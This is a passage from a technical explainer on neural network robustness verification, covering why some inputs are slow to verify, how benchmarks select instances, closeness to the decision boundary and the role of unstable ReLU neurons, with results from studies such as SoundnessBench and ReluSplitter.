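Dropping the unfinished images and reporting the error among the rest would be misleading, because the unfinished images differ from the others. Images that finish early are mostly those that an attack breaks easily or that quickly computed bounds can prove robust. Those left over tend to lie close to a decision boundary or to have loose bounds, for reasons that the next sections explain.

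Tjeng and colleagues verified the same MNIST network with three optimisers. Gurobi, a commercial program, finished all 10,000 images and found an adversarial error of 4.38%. GLPK, a free program, left 380 images unfinished, so it could only place the error between 3.50% and 7.30%. Comparing the two results shows that 88 of the unfinished images were non-robust and 292 were robust.

Of the unfinished images, 23% were non-robust, compared with about 2.5% of all correctly classified images. Dropping the unfinished images would have given an error of 3.64%, which is too low, and counting them all as failures would have given 7.30%, which is much too high. The 23% figure is known only because a stronger optimiser finished verifying those images. The proportion also depends on which optimiser was used first. With Cbc, another free program, 52 images remained unfinished, and 8 of them were non-robust.

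### How benchmark builders choose inputs

Competition results say little about how long an ordinary test image takes, because benchmark builders often select the inputs for difficulty. An image that every verifier settles immediately is no help in comparing them. The builders use several methods:

- For the CIFAR-100 set, which uses photographs in 100 classes, they removed images that plain CROWN could prove. They kept some with counterexamples, about 18% of the set, to catch verifiers that give false proofs.
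- For a set built on vision transformers, a different type of image network, they removed images that either an attack or a CROWN-like method could settle.
- For the Oval21 set, they adjusted ε separately for each image, using binary search to find a value at which both attacks and incomplete methods failed.
- For the SRI ResNet set, they searched for the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded, up to a maximum of 0.005, and then used 0.7 times that value.

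The last two methods choose ε separately for each image, from the range where that image is difficult to verify. This removes much of the natural variation between inputs.

Filtering can remove nearly all the instances that methods using little compute can prove. On the CIFAR-100 set in 2026, the minimal tool SuperSimple proved none of the 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. On the CORA set, whose builders describe no such filter, SuperSimple proved 21 and α,β-CROWN proved 25. Filtering is only part of the explanation, because the CORA networks are also smaller, which suits a tool that runs without a graphics processor.

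The rules also restrict slow instances. The time limits in a benchmark may normally add up to no more than six hours, so a set of 100 instances can allow at most 3.6 minutes each. Liao and colleagues complain that the competition has concentrated on fairly easy instances, solvable within tens of seconds, and that developers have optimised their verifiers for them. This is compatible with the filtering, since the builders remove many of the inputs that take almost no time, and developers have little reason to work on inputs that would take hours when the limits are so short.

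The way instances are selected can greatly change the share that time out, as the set built from Kaulen's six classifiers shows. From each network's 10,000 images, Kaulen sampled two that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. Timeouts make up 30% of this set but 5% of the original runs. α,β-CROWN had solved 95% of the full collection with 1,000 seconds per image, but it solved 63% of the selected instances in the competition, where the limit averaged 360 seconds.

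## Closeness to the decision boundary

On a given network, the inputs that are slow to verify often have a robustness radius close to the chosen ε. We can see why by letting ε grow from zero for one correctly classified input.

The worst-case margin m can only fall as ε grows, because each larger region contains all the smaller ones. It starts at the clean margin and reaches zero at the robustness radius r. The relaxation gap g usually grows with ε, since a larger region gives wider bounds on every neuron. The relaxation's lower bound, m − g, therefore reaches zero at a smaller ε than m does. Below that ε, this bound alone proves the input robust. Between that ε and r, the input is still robust, but proving it requires a search.

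An attack can't succeed when ε is below r, because there are no counterexamples, and it may still fail for some distance above r. The values of ε that are slow to verify therefore form a band around r, which starts where the best quick-to-compute bound fails and ends where the attack begins to succeed. In the earlier two-neuron network, with the input fixed at (0, 0), m is 2.5 − 2ε and the triangle bound is 2.5 − 3ε, so the band starts at about 0.83 and r is 1.25.

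Within the band, a robust input generally becomes harder to verify as ε approaches r. The verifier needs a positive lower bound on every subproblem, including the one that contains the worst point. The true minimum in that subproblem is m, so the gap between the bound and the minimum must be less than m. If m is 1, a gap of 0.5 is small enough, but if m is 0.001, the verifier has to keep splitting until the gap is below 0.001.

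For a ReLU network, the search tree has a maximum depth, which limits how long an input near the decision boundary can take to verify. On a small network, even the maximum time can be short.

When ε is just above r, counterexamples exist but fill very little of the region. Suppose the margin is linear and equally sensitive to ten coordinates, and ε is 1% larger than r. Counterexamples then make up about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ of the region, so random guessing would almost never find one. A gradient attack would still find one at once, because the gradient of a linear function points to the same corner from everywhere. A gradient attack misses rare counterexamples only if the margin is also uneven, so that from most starting points the attack ends at a local minimum where the margin is still positive. The verifier must then search for the counterexample, and it can never discard the subproblem that contains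 it.

### Clean margin, worst-case margin and radius

People call an input "close to the boundary" when its clean margin, worst-case margin or robustness radius is small. These three quantities can rank the same inputs differently.

A linear margin shows how they are related. Let S be the sum of the absolute sensitivities of the margin to each coordinate. Moving every coordinate by ε in the worst direction lowers the margin by εS, so

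m = M(x) − εS  and  r = M(x)/S

The table applies these formulas to two invented inputs.

| Input | Clean margin M(x) | Sensitivity S | Radius r | Worst-case margin m at ε = 0.019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 1.24 |

With two classes and a softmax output, the network would give the correct class a probability of 99.995% on input A and 88% on input B, yet A is much closer to the boundary. If the relaxation gap were 0.8 for both, the bounds would prove B robust immediately, but the verifier would need to search to settle A.

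A confident prediction can therefore be hard to verify, because confidence depends only on the scores at the centre of the region, not on how fast they change around it. In an image, small sensitivities add up over many pixels. For a 784-pixel digit, an average sensitivity of only 0.64 per pixel gives S = 500.

Confidence also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying a network's final layer by ten multiplies the clean margin, the worst-case margin and the lower bound by ten, and pushes the stated probability towards 100%. The radius and the sign of every bound stay the same, so verification is no easier, apart from rounding effects.

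The radius does not depend on this scale, but it does depend on the network as well as the image, so an image close to one network's boundary can be far from another's. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues estimated this radius, which they call the critical ε, for images from the MNIST digit set on 12 conventionally trained networks. They then ranked the images by radius for each network and compared the rankings for every pair of networks, with 1 meaning identical rankings and 0 meaning no relationship. The average was 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images, and one pair scored only 0.13 on test images.

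### Measurements near the radius

The most direct test would be to record the running time for one input at many values of ε. Two studies come fairly close to doing this.

Bunel and colleagues kept a small architecture fixed, with ten inputs and four layers of 25 neurons, and varied the worst-case margin over twelve values from −10,000 to 10,000. For almost all the solvers, properties with margins far from zero were easy to prove or disprove, and those with margins near zero took much longer. This supports the idea that verification time peaks where the property changes from true to false, although the study varied the margin instead of ε. The data set had only 27 networks, and the researchers advise care in generalising from it.

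They also verified digit images at seven values of ε on each of two larger networks, and noted that difficulty depends on both ε and network size. But their plots for these networks combine all the values of ε, so the plots don't show which value makes verification hardest.

Bosman and colleagues searched for the radius of each image by running a verifier at different values of ε, with a limit of one hour per run. For the MNIST networks, these values were 0.002 apart. For each image, they report the largest ε with a proof and the smallest ε with a counterexample. Sometimes the runs between these two values timed out or ran out of memory, which left a wider interval in which the radius could lie. They attribute the many such failures on their harder networks to the complexity of questions close to the transition from robust to non-robust.

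The table gives their results for test images on three MNIST architectures. The first two are fully connected and the third is convolutional. The adversarial training used PGD attacks.

| Architecture | Training | Mean radius proved | Images with unfinished runs at the transition | Mean width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nn | Standard | 0.031 | 4.9% | 0.002 |
| nn | Adversarial | 0.268 | 35.1% | 0.003 |
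| relu_4_1024 | Standard | 0.073 | 19.4% | 0.003 |
| relu_4_1024 | Adversarial | 0.290 | 31.2% | 0.003 |
| convMedG | Standard | 0.127 | 78.0% | 0.016 |
| convMedG | Adversarial (0.1) | 0.133 | 98.9% | 0.053 |

These figures are consistent with a peak near the radius but don't measure one, because they include only the failures between the last proof and the first counterexample, which are near the transition by definition. They also don't show whether the failed runs were on the robust or the non-robust side.

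The same study shows that being close to the boundary is often not enough to cause a timeout. Across the 12 conventionally trained networks, only 61 of 2,301 searches had an unfinished run at the transition. In the other 97%, the verifier answered two queries 0.002 apart, one on each side of the radius. The mean radius on these networks ranged from 0.027 to 0.073, so that gap was roughly 3% to 7% of the mean. But on the adversarially trained convMedG network, the average unresolved interval was about 40% as wide as the average radius proved.

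Bunel and colleagues' CollisionDetection set also shows that closeness alone does not make an input slow to verify. It has 500 questions about a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The questions come from a binary search for the size of the region in which the prediction stays the same, so some lie extremely close to the boundary. Most solvers still settled all of them in about ten seconds. The network has only two hidden layers, of 40 and 19 units, so even an exact analysis takes little computation.

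The number of inputs near the boundary also depends on the choice of ε. For 11 of the 12 conventional networks, Bosman and colleagues found radii consistent with a log-normal distribution, a bell shape with a long right tail. On one of these networks, relu_9_200, the radii of the training images had a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. In a log-normal distribution with these values, about 5% of images have a radius within 10% of ε when ε is 0.03, about 16% when it is 0.06, and about 4% when it is 0.15. If the hard inputs are those near the boundary, this network should have about three times as many at 0.06 as at 0.03. Verification time may not follow this pattern exactly, because the bounds also become looser as ε grows.

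### Moving an input towards the boundary

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* describes a more controlled experiment, in which the researchers chose each region's distance from a known point on the boundary. They used two-class networks whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power instead of applying a ReLU, so the margin is a polynomial.

To build an instance, they drew a random line through the input space and found a point p on it where the margin was zero, which meant p was on the boundary. They then moved every coordinate of p by 0.02 in the direction that raised the margin and used the result as the input. They set ε to 0.02 minus a chosen buffer, so the region stopped just short of p.

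The table shows the results of reducing the buffer on networks with 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and power 10. The researchers ran α,β-CROWN on five instances per setting, with a limit of 300 seconds.

| Buffer | ε | Proved robust | Timeouts | Mean time, proved runs | Mean time, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.015 | 5 | 0 | 7.88 s | 7.88 s |
| 0.001 | 0.019 | 4 | 1 | 6.58 s | 66.72 s |
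| 0.0001 | 0.0199 | 1 | 4 | 7.94 s | 248.96 s |

The runs that finished took about the same time at every buffer, so the rise in the average comes entirely from the timeouts. Ordinary test images show the same split between quick and unfinished runs. However, each setting has only five instances, so a single instance changes the timeout rate by 20 percentage points, and the 7.94 seconds at the smallest buffer comes from a single proved run.

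In a separate comparison in the same paper, with a limit of 360 seconds, finished runs did take longer at smaller buffers. At a buffer of 0.005, α,β-CROWN took about 8 seconds on most of the networks with powers up to 16. At buffers of 0.002, 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0002, it took between 32 and 35 seconds on the one instance tested at each. At 0.0001 it timed out. NeuralSAT, another verifier, timed out at all five of these smaller buffers.

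The buffer is an upper limit on how far the region is from the boundary, because another part of the boundary could be closer than p. To check that the boundary did not enter the region, the researchers ran a numerical search from 50 random starting points for places where the margin was close to zero. They discarded any instance where the search found one, but such a search can miss a crossing. The ten instances that α,β-CROWN proved are robust if its proofs are correct. For the five that timed out, the search is the only evidence of robustness.

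With the buffer fixed at 0.005, raising the power from 16 to 22 also increased the timeouts, from none to three out of five. Changing the number of inputs or hidden neurons had much less effect.

### Fractions of the exact radius, and false counterexamples

For small ReLU networks, it is possible to compute the radius before choosing ε. The same researchers did this with mixed-integer programming. For each wrong class, an optimiser found the smallest change to the input that would make that class's score at least equal to the correct class's. The robustness radius is the size of the smallest of these changes, so any smaller ε gives an instance that is robust by construction.

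The 31 near-boundary instances used networks with 50 inputs, five classes and hidden layers of 5 to 100 neurons, with ε set to fractions of the radius that included 0.5, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999. With 600 seconds per instance, NeuralSAT proved 27, nnenum proved 24, and α,β-CROWN, Marabou and PyRAT proved 19 each. The verifier ranked highest in the 2026 competition was therefore not the best on these instances. These totals combine all the fractions and several network sizes, so they do not isolate the effect of distance.

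Several verifiers also reported counterexamples that did not exist when ε was 0.999 times the exact radius. Across all 225 instances in the study, which included other constructions, Marabou reported five false counterexamples, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. The researchers attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerance.

Solvers usually accept a constraint that holds to within a small error, and m becomes very small near the radius. If m is smaller than that error, a solver can accept a point as a counterexample even though the correct class still wins there. For the input (0, 0) on the two-neuron network, m is 0.0025 at 0.999 times the radius. At 0.99999 times the radius it is 0.000025, which is below the output tolerance of 0.0001 that the 2026 competition allows for counterexamples.

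Bunel and colleagues had already seen this effect on the CollisionDetection set, where a direct encoding of the problem in the Gurobi optimiser produced several incorrect counterexamples. Such errors are usually easy to catch by running the network on the reported point. A false proof is harder to detect because there is no single point to check.

The exact-radius method can also expose false proofs if ε is set slightly above the radius instead of below it. When the researchers tried this, one verifier reported some non-robust inputs as robust. The cause was a programming error, not rounding. A preliminary step checked several possible violations in turn but returned only the last result, so it could lose a counterexample it had already found. The developers have since fixed the error.

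### Counterexamples that attacks miss

Tjeng and colleagues compared their complete verifier with a strong gradient attack on networks with different architectures and training methods. The verifier found more counterexamples, so the attack must have missed some.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such cases in *SoundnessBench* by training networks to contain counterexamples that attacks would miss. The benchmark is mainly meant to catch verifiers that give false proofs, but it also shows what happens when the attack stage fails on a non-robust input.

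The inputs were small and artificial, with 10, 25 or 75 coordinates and random labels from two classes, and ε was 0.2 or 0.5. Each of the 26 networks had ten inputs with one counterexample planted near each. Every coordinate of a planted point differed from the original input by 98% to 100% of ε, which put the point close to a corner of the region. Unless a closer counterexample exists, the original input's robustness radius is within about 2% of ε.

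The training objective had two conflicting parts. The first trained the network to misclassify the planted points by a small score difference, with a target of 0.01, because a larger difference made the points easier for attacks to find. The second was adversarial training, which trained the network to correctly classify the points that a PGD attack found elsewhere in the region. Training only on the latest attack points tended to undo what the network had learned from earlier ones, so the researchers trained on all the attack points from the last 300 rounds.

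Zhou and colleagues then tried to find the planted counterexamples with much stronger attacks: PGD with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, and AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods. The attacks missed 206 of the 260. For two of the networks, the researchers also measured how far the planted points were from the nearest correctly classified point they could find. The average distance was 0.00026 on one network, where ε was 0.5, and 0.00073 on the other, where ε was 0.2. The planted points are therefore just across the decision boundary, which is why attacks miss them, according to Zhou and colleagues.

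The verifiers rarely found the hidden counterexamples either. The researchers tested seven versions and settings of four verifiers, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. On the networks with two convolutional layers, none of the seven settled any of the 34 instances that had hidden counterexamples. Results on the other ReLU networks were only slightly better.

The main exception was a pair of networks with sigmoid neurons, which use a smooth S-shaped function instead of a ReLU. Zhou and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 65% of the instances on these networks when it split the input region. This figure averages the success rates of the two networks, one with a single hidden counterexample and the other with ten. Counted together, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for four of the eleven instances, or 36%.

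Closeness to the boundary may not be the only reason for these failures. Each network also came with ten ordinary inputs that had no planted counterexample, and the attacks found no counterexamples near them. With neuron splitting, α,β-CROWN proved only 45% of these inputs robust on the networks with one convolutional layer, 32.5% with two and 17.5% with three. The networks are therefore hard to verify even around ordinary inputs, although they are tiny for image classification.

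The benchmark exposed false proofs from three verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported that some inputs with hidden counterexamples were robust, on networks with an average-pooling layer, which replaces small patches of values with their averages. Both verifiers used a software library written as if the patches never overlapped or left gaps, and the library's developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases. The version of Marabou from the 2023 competition also gave false proofs on one of the networks with tanh neurons and on both vision transformers. Marabou's developers suspected that the problem came from how it interacted with Gurobi, but the exact cause remained unknown.

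## Neurons whose state the bounds cannot settle

The closer an input lies to the decision boundary, the less room there is for error in the verifier's bounds. For a verifier that uses linear bounds on a ReLU network, all of that error comes from unstable neurons, so inputs with many of them should be slow to verify. The evidence only partly supports this prediction. The number of unstable neurons in a network also varies with the input, ε and the method used to compute the bounds.

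### How an input gets its count

Every neuron has a switching surface, the set of inputs at which its sum z is exactly zero. The neuron is on at one side of the surface and off at the other. In the first layer, z is a weighted sum of the input coordinates. If the neuron's weights are w, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, then z ranges over the region from z(x) − ε‖w‖₁ to z(x) + ε‖w‖₁. The neuron is therefore unstable exactly when

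|z(x)| / ‖w‖₁ < ε

The left side is the distance from x to the switching surface, measured as the largest change to any coordinate. In the earlier two-neuron network, the point (a, 0) is |a|/2 from each neuron's switching surface, so both neurons are unstable at ε = 1 when a lies between −2 and 2.

Tjeng and colleagues allow only changes to an image that keep every pixel between 0 and 1, so a black pixel can only become brighter and a white one only darker. If every pixel is fully black or fully white, each first-layer neuron has a range half as wide as the formula gives. A grey image gets the full width, so two images with the same ε can have regions of different sizes.

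In later layers, a neuron's range depends on the outputs of earlier neurons. An always-off neuron outputs 0 throughout the region, so it passes on no variation. An always-on neuron passes on its whole range, but linear bounds describe its output exactly, so contributions that cancel in the network also cancel in the bounds. An unstable neuron passes on some variation, and linear bounds only approximate its output.

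Two similar inputs can therefore have very different numbers of unstable neurons. Suppose that on input A, four first-layer neurons all have sums between −2.1 and −0.1, so they are off and output 0. On input B, their sums are 0.3 higher, between −1.8 and 0.2, so all four are unstable and each can output anything from 0 to 0.2. Now let each second-layer neuron add two of these outputs, subtract the other two and add a constant b. On input A its sum is exactly b, so it is stable. On input B, interval bounds put its sum between b − 0.4 and b + 0.4, so it is unstable if b is between −0.4 and 0.4. If 40 second-layer neurons have b in that range, input A has no unstable neurons in these two layers and input B has 44.

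One construction in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* uses the opposite effect. Its first neurons are all off throughout the region, so the rest of the network receives a constant input and every later neuron is stable, however many there are. Four of the five verifiers tested proved all five instances of this kind, in 3.6 to 5.6 seconds on average, and the fifth did not support these networks.

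The number of unstable neurons generally rises with ε, because a larger region crosses more of the surfaces where neurons switch on or off. Tjeng and colleagues varied ε on three MNIST networks, and the count rose on all three. On a small convolutional network with certified training at ε = 0.1, it rose sharply once ε passed 0.102. The other two networks, also trained to be robust at or near 0.1, showed no such abrupt change. Certified training probably moved many neurons just far enough from zero to be stable at the training radius. Slightly beyond that radius, the ranges of some would include zero, which would widen the ranges of neurons in later layers. The researchers plotted the counts for these values of ε but not the verification times.

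### Neurons that really switch, and neurons that only might

In the first layer, interval bounds are exact, so every unstable neuron there is on at some points of the region and off at others. In later layers, a neuron may be stable even though the bounds are too loose to prove it.

The stress-testing paper contains a pattern that produces this error. Two neurons receive the same quantity s plus different constants, and the network subtracts one output from the other. For example, if s ranges from −1 to 1, then ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s) is always between 0 and 0.5. Interval bounds are computed as if the two outputs were independent, which gives a range of −1 to 1.5. A further neuron that adds 0.1 to this difference is always on, but its interval runs from −0.9 to 1.6, so the verifier counts it as unstable.

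Better bounds can reduce the number of such neurons, but they take longer to compute. Tjeng and colleagues compute interval bounds first and solve linear programs only for the neurons that remain unstable. They stop as soon as either bound shows that a neuron cannot change state, since a more precise range for a stable neuron would not help. Using linear programs for every neuron from the start more than doubled the average time for computing bounds, to 7.66 seconds per image, and did not shorten the search.

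They also tested much looser bounds, calculating each neuron's range over all possible images and applying the limit of ε = 0.1 only when solving the final problem. The network, the images and the correct answers were unchanged. The average solving time rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds, the average number of search nodes from about 2 to 650, and the median number of nodes from 0 to 65. This is strong evidence that loose ranges for individual neurons slow down solving. The experiment doesn't show how much of the slowdown came from having more unstable neurons and how much came from the looser relaxation of neurons that were already unstable.

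A verifier can also settle more neurons during the search, because each split restricts the values the other neurons can take. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) added a step to the verifier NeuralSAT that tries to prove more neurons stable during the search. On 51 difficult MNIST problems, this step took a noticeable share of the running time. It settled few neurons on average, though the number varied widely. Even so, NeuralSAT solved more problems with the step than without it, and took less time on those it solved.

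Many verifiers leave these neurons unsettled because recomputing every neuron's bounds for every subproblem is slow. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, where recomputing all the bounds can take 10 seconds per subproblem. The paper's faster method keeps the linear bounds from the start of the run and re-evaluates them over a smaller input box, which takes 0.3 seconds.

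Counts from different papers are hard to compare. The stress-testing paper counts neurons that interval bounds leave unsettled, while Tjeng and colleagues count those still unsettled after linear programming, which can be far fewer for the same input.

### What one unstable neuron costs

An unstable neuron introduces relaxation error, may require the search to split into cases and, in a mixed-integer formulation, adds a binary variable. In the worst case, each additional unstable ReLU doubles the number of on-off combinations to check.

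A plain count of unstable neurons ignores how much each one affects the margin. The relaxation error depends on where zero falls in the neuron's range. With the triangle relaxation, a range from −1 to 1 gives an error of up to 0.5, but a range from −0.1 to 1.9, which is just as wide, gives at most 0.095. The effect of this error on the margin also depends on the weights between the neuron and the output. If an unstable neuron has no influence on the margin, the verifier never needs to split it.

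For smooth activations such as the sigmoid, there is no single point at which the neuron switches. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues extend the definition by looking at the linear lower and upper bounds that the verifier uses for the activation over the range [l, u]. The envelope gap is the greatest vertical distance between these two lines:

δ = max { upper line at z − lower line at z : l ≤ z ≤ u }

The neuron is stable if δ = 0 and unstable if δ > 0. For a ReLU this gives the usual definition, because both lines can match the function exactly only if the range does not cross zero.

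A sigmoid is curved everywhere, so strictly, every sigmoid neuron is unstable unless its range is a single point. Verifiers often approximate the curve with several straight segments, and then count a neuron as unstable if its range covers more than one. A ReLU has two segments, while a smooth function has as many as the approximation uses.

The stress-testing paper instead counts a neuron as unstable if the slope of its activation varies by more than a chosen threshold over the range. The slope of a sigmoid varies by 0.0006 between z = −0.1 and 0.1, by 0.015 between 4 and 6, and by 0.145 between 0 and 2. With a threshold of 0.1, the neuron would be unstable only over the last of these ranges. The number of unstable neurons in a smooth network therefore depends on the threshold, which a ReLU network does not need.

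### What averages over networks show

Tjeng and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of the number of unstable neurons with verification time. The table shows their averages for eleven combinations of network and ε. The column for classes ruled out counts how many of the nine wrong classes the bounds alone eliminate.

| Images | Network and training | ε | ReLU neurons | Unstable | Classes ruled out | Search nodes | Time |
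|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 2 | 3.52 s |
| MNIST | Small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 750 | 135.74 s |
| MNIST | Large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 8 | 46.33 s |
| MNIST | Two hidden layers, adversarial | 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 87 | 3.69 s |
| MNIST | One hidden layer, certified | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 4,641 | 312.43 s |
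| MNIST | Small convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 4,804 | 116 | 5.84 | 16 | 7.32 s |
| MNIST | Small convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 4,804 | 151 | 4.57 | 32 | 5.13 s |
| MNIST | Large convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 48,064 | 576 | 5.43 | 306 | 98.79 s |
| MNIST | Small convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 4,804 | 173 | 2.67 | 57 | 5.07 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 | 7.06 | 196 | 22.41 s |
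| CIFAR-10 | Residual, certified | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.94 | 41 | 15.23 s |

The best-known comparison is between the networks in the first two rows, which have the same architecture. The second had 4.5 times as many unstable neurons and took almost 40 times as long to verify. Tjeng and colleagues conclude that solving time is more closely related to the number of unstable neurons and the number of classes left open than to the total number of neurons.

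The rest of the table supports this, with large exceptions. Across the eleven rows, mean time has a rank correlation of about 0.67 with the number of unstable neurons and 0.25 with the total number of ReLU neurons. But the residual network had by far the most unstable neurons, 1,906, and took only 15 seconds. The slowest network had 298, and five of the other networks had more. About 60% of the slowest network's neurons were unstable, and the bounds never ruled out any wrong class. In the residual network, less than 2% were unstable, and on average the bounds left only about two wrong classes to rule out.

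Verification time correlates with the number of unstable neurons partly for reasons other than search. The large convolutional network at ε = 0.1 averaged 46 seconds but only eight search nodes, so most of its time probably went into computing bounds for 48,064 neurons. If the ranking uses search nodes instead of time, the correlation with unstable neurons falls to about 0.41.

Eleven rows is also a small sample, and the rows are not independent, since several share an architecture and a training method. Even the first two rows differ in more than the count. One network had certified training and the other adversarial training, and the bounds ruled out about twice as many classes on the network with certified training.

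The larger problem is that these figures are averages for whole networks. They could be the same even if the slow images on each network had no more unstable neurons than the fast ones. To find out whether the slow images had more, we would need the count and the running time for each image on a single network, and Tjeng and colleagues published neither.

The stress-testing paper comes closer, because it compares each instance's share of unstable neurons with whether verifiers timed out. The share had little effect on the timeout rate when the margin was sensitive to only a few input coordinates. However, the instances come from many networks, several of them built to be difficult in a particular way, so the paper doesn't compare inputs to one network either. The earlier two-neuron example does, on a tiny scale, and the number of unstable neurons did not determine which stage ended the run.

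### Adding unstable neurons without changing the function

A cleaner test is to add unstable neurons to one verification instance and change nothing else. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, built ReluSplitter, which does almost this. It replaces a stable neuron with three neurons that together compute the same output.

Their worked example has two inputs, with x₁ between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. One neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1). Its sum lies between 3 and 7, so it is always on. ReluSplitter picks a value inside this range, here 4.5, and creates two neurons that switch when the sum passes it:

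n_a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5), with a sum between −1.5 and 2.5

n_b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 3.5), with a sum between −2.5 and 1.5

Both are unstable. A third neuron in the next layer puts the original value back together:

n_m = ReLU(n_a − n_b + 4.5)

The two new sums are always negatives of each other, so n_a and n_b are never both on, and n_a − n_b always equals x₁ + x₂ − 3.5. Adding 4.5 gives the original x₁ + x₂ + 1. The change raises the number of unstable neurons in the example network from two to four and the number of on-off combinations from 4 to 16, although the combinations with both n_a and n_b on cannot occur.

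A relaxation that treats n_a and n_b separately does not capture how they are related. Where both sums are zero, the triangle for n_a allows an output of up to 0.94 while n_b outputs 0. The relaxed n_m can therefore be 0.94 too high or, by the same reasoning, 0.94 too low, although the original neuron had no error. The function is the same, so the clean margin, worst-case margin and robustness radius are unchanged, and only the relaxation gap and the possible splits differ.

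The replacement also makes the network larger. Each split neuron becomes three, each of the layer's other neurons needs an extra neuron to carry its output forward, and the network gains a layer. To measure the effect of size separately, Li and Nguyen built a control version of each instance with the same added structure but settings that create no new instability.

They started with instances that the verifiers could solve within 60 or 120 seconds, and tripled the time limit for the modified versions. They split always-on neurons in the first ReLU layer of fully connected networks, and every filter in the first ReLU layer of convolutional networks. They ran each version five times and used the median time. The table shows the slowdown, which is the new time divided by the original time, minus one, so 0 means no change and 5 means six times as long.

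| Benchmark | Verifier | Control, mean | ReluSplitter, mean | ReluSplitter, median | ReluSplitter, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (156 instances) | α,β-CROWN | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| | Marabou | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 55.59 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 5.72 |
| | nnenum | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 3.91 |
| MNIST_FC (41) | α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 | 148.78 |
| | Marabou | −0.23 | 5.59 | 0.72 | 19.04 |
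| | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 0.29 | 65.16 |
| | nnenum | 0.58 | 6.49 | 3.73 | 53.66 |
| Oval21 (86) | α,β-CROWN | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.87 | 25.16 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 8.83 | 1.63 | 44.52 |
| SRI ResNet (67) | α,β-CROWN | 3.05 | 6.23 | 0.06 | 185.23 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.07 | 3.94 | 0.88 | 78.40 |

On MNIST_FC, a set of fully connected digit classifiers, each of the four verifiers slowed down by a mean factor of more than five, and the control accounts for very little of that slowdown. Unstable neurons can therefore make verification much slower even when the network's function stays the same.

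The medians are much smaller. For α,β-CROWN on MNIST_FC, the typical instance took only 10% longer, and the worst instance contributed about a third of the mean. Li and Nguyen explain that most of the running time on the quickest instances is fixed overhead, such as loading the network, so adding neurons barely changes it. Other instances may still have a worst-case margin larger than the increased relaxation gap, so they need no search.

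Every verifier had solved all 41 original MNIST_FC instances. After the change, NeuralSAT still solved all of them, but nnenum timed out on one, α,β-CROWN on three and Marabou on 13. On the two image sets with convolutional networks, Li and Nguyen reran 55 modified instances that had timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT, this time with a limit of 20 minutes, and only seven finished. Since the recorded time for a timeout stops at the limit, the table understates the largest slowdowns.

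On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, α,β-CROWN did not slow down on average, probably because it splits the input region there instead of the neurons. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues also split the input region when they run it on this benchmark. When the input region is split, extra unstable neurons loosen the bounds but do not add anything to split.

On the SRI ResNet set, the control slowed α,β-CROWN by a factor of four on average, and the verifier timed out on some control instances whose original and ReluSplitter versions it solved quickly. Marabou was faster on the MNIST_FC controls than on the originals. The added structure can therefore speed up or slow down a verifier for reasons unrelated to stability.

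The experiment also provides only limited evidence about ordinary inputs. The new neurons come in mirrored pairs, so deciding the state of one decides the other, which is rarely true of neurons in a trained network. They are also all near the start of the network, where an error can spread through every later layer, so the same number of unstable neurons in the last layer might matter much less.

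### Training networks to keep their neurons stable

Researchers have also tried to make verification faster by training networks to have fewer unstable neurons. Tjeng and colleagues suggested a training penalty for this, and in 2019 Xiao, Tjeng and others introduced one called ReLU Stable. It pushes each neuron's lower and upper bounds towards the same sign.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, point out that these bounds depend on ε, so the benefit may not last when ε changes. Their method searches the region around each training image for a point where the neurons behave as differently as possible from how they behave on the image itself, then penalises the difference, all without computing bounds. Because a neuron's on-or-off state gives training no gradient to follow, the method compares the sums in each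 layer by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

The MNIST networks were trained at ε = 0.3, and α,β-CROWN had 120 seconds for each of 1,000 images. The table shows results for one architecture, verified at ε = 0.2. Madry and TRADES are two standard forms of adversarial training.

| Training | Test accuracy | Stable neurons | Proved robust | Mean time |
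|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 99.1% | 27.7% | 85.6% | 20.8 s |
| Madry | 98.3% | 66.1% | 71.3% | 30.2 s |
| ReLU Stable | 99.2% | 20.5% | 71.8% | 39.1 s |
| Neuron consistency | 98.9% | 68.0% | 91.8% | 8.7 s |

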